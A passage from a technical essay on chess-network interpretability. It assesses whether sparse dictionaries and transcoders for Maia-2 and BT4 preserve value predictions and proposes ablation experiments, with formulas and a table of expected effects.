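*Playing Dumb* appears to be the only paper that compares a chess network's value output before and after a dictionary's reconstruction replaces part of the network's activations. It reports in an appendix that Maia-2's win-rate predictions stay close to the originals at all rating settings, but it shows this only in a plot and gives no number in the text. Judging from the plot, Maia-2's dictionaries pass the replacement test, the second of the five tests described earlier.

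The significance of this result depends on how much the feed-forward outputs affect the value, because the dictionaries reconstruct only those outputs. The contributions of the convolutional stage and the attention layers bypass the dictionaries. If the feed-forward layer has little influence on the value, even a dictionary that returned the same vector for every position would barely change it.

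A stricter score would compare the dictionary with exactly that baseline:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb E\,[V(\hat x) - V(x)]^2}{\mathbb E\,[V(\bar x) - V(x)]^2},$$

where $V$ is the win-rate prediction, $x$ the layer's output, $\hat x$ its reconstruction and $\bar x$ its average over many positions. Suppose that the reconstruction typically changes the prediction by 1.5 percentage points, which would look small in a plot. If the average vector changes it by only 2 points, the score is 1 − 2.25/4, or about 44%. The dictionary would then have lost more than half of what the layer contributes to the value.

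Maia-2 would be a convenient network for studying this question further, because its policy and value heads take the same vector of 1,024 numbers as input. To estimate a steered feature's effect on the predicted win rate, one can take the earlier formula for its effect on the move scores and replace the policy head's weights with the gradient of the value. Repeating the steering runs and recording the win rate would test that estimate.

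### The missing experiment

BT4 is the best place to test whether features explain a value, because sparse substitutes already exist for all of its attention and feed-forward layers. The policy and value heads share the same body, so each ablation that Lin and colleagues ran for the policy could also have yielded a value at almost no extra cost. For each ablated feature $f$, one would record

$$\Delta L(f) = \log\frac{p'_{\text{win}}}{p'_{\text{loss}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{win}}}{p_{\text{loss}}},$$

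with primes for the probabilities after the ablation, along with the change in the probability of a draw. If an ablation changes the prediction from 60% win, 30% draw and 10% loss to 72%, 22% and 6%, then $\Delta L$ is log 12 − log 6, or 0.69. The odds of winning against losing have doubled.

Ablating every active feature in thousands of positions would take too long. The gradient formula given earlier provides a first estimate of each feature's effect from one backward pass, so full ablations could be limited to the few hundred features with the largest estimates. At least half of the positions should have level material and values between −0.8 and 0.8.

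Several of the labels that Lin and colleagues assigned imply which way the value should move for the player whose turn it is:

| Feature label | Kind and layer | Value after ablation should |
|---|---|---|
| One's own pawn stands here | Transcoder, 0 | fall |
| An enemy knight stands here | Transcoder, 0 | rise |
| The enemy queen threatens mate here | Transcoder, 1 | rise |
| A check will cost one's own rook or queen | Transcoder, 3 | rise |
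| One's own pawn can capture a piece here | Transcoder, 6 | fall |

The share of correct directions would be informative only when compared with the share for unrelated features of similar strength on the same squares. Some directions will be wrong even if every label is right, because a pawn that blocks its own side's rook, for example, may make a position worse.

The two features for pieces allow a more exact test. One could ablate the pawn feature on a square, then undo the ablation and remove the pawn itself, and compare the two changes in value. The same comparison in the queen-mate position gave nearly identical move probabilities. With a similar feature for each type of piece, one could express the average effects in pawns and compare them with the weights from AlphaZero. Those weights measure how the value varies with piece counts, whereas the ablations would measure how much the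 value depends on the network's own representation of each piece.

Explaining an evaluation also requires connecting such features to the ones in layer 14. For instance, one could ablate the mate-threat feature in layer 1 and measure how much the low-value feature's activation falls. Lin and colleagues' method for drawing arrows between features already does this calculation, and would only need to end at the value features instead of at a move. One would also have to ablate the value features to check that the value head relies on them.

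The method that Sandmann and colleagues used to read moves from intermediate layers could help find the features that affect the evaluation. It would give a rough estimate of the value after each layer if the value head replaced the policy head. If the estimate for a position with a queen sacrifice rose from 0.1 to 0.8 between layers 9 and 11, the features that became active there would be the first to ablate.

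Networks that output only values would be simpler to analyze, because a feature in them can affect the choice of move only through a value. DeepMind trained a chess transformer on Stockfish's evaluations that plays without search by comparing the predicted values of its legal moves. The largest version, with 270 million parameters, solved 94.2% of the puzzles that Monroe and colleagues used. Stockfish's own network also outputs an evaluation and no move probabilities. The reviews of earlier work in *Playing Dumb* and in the papers by Lin and Sandmann and their colleagues mention no dictionary study of either network.

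The closest evidence is the earlier probe experiment on pinned pieces, in which the predicted values changed but the recommended move usually did not. A dictionary study that recorded only the chosen move would have missed most of that effect.
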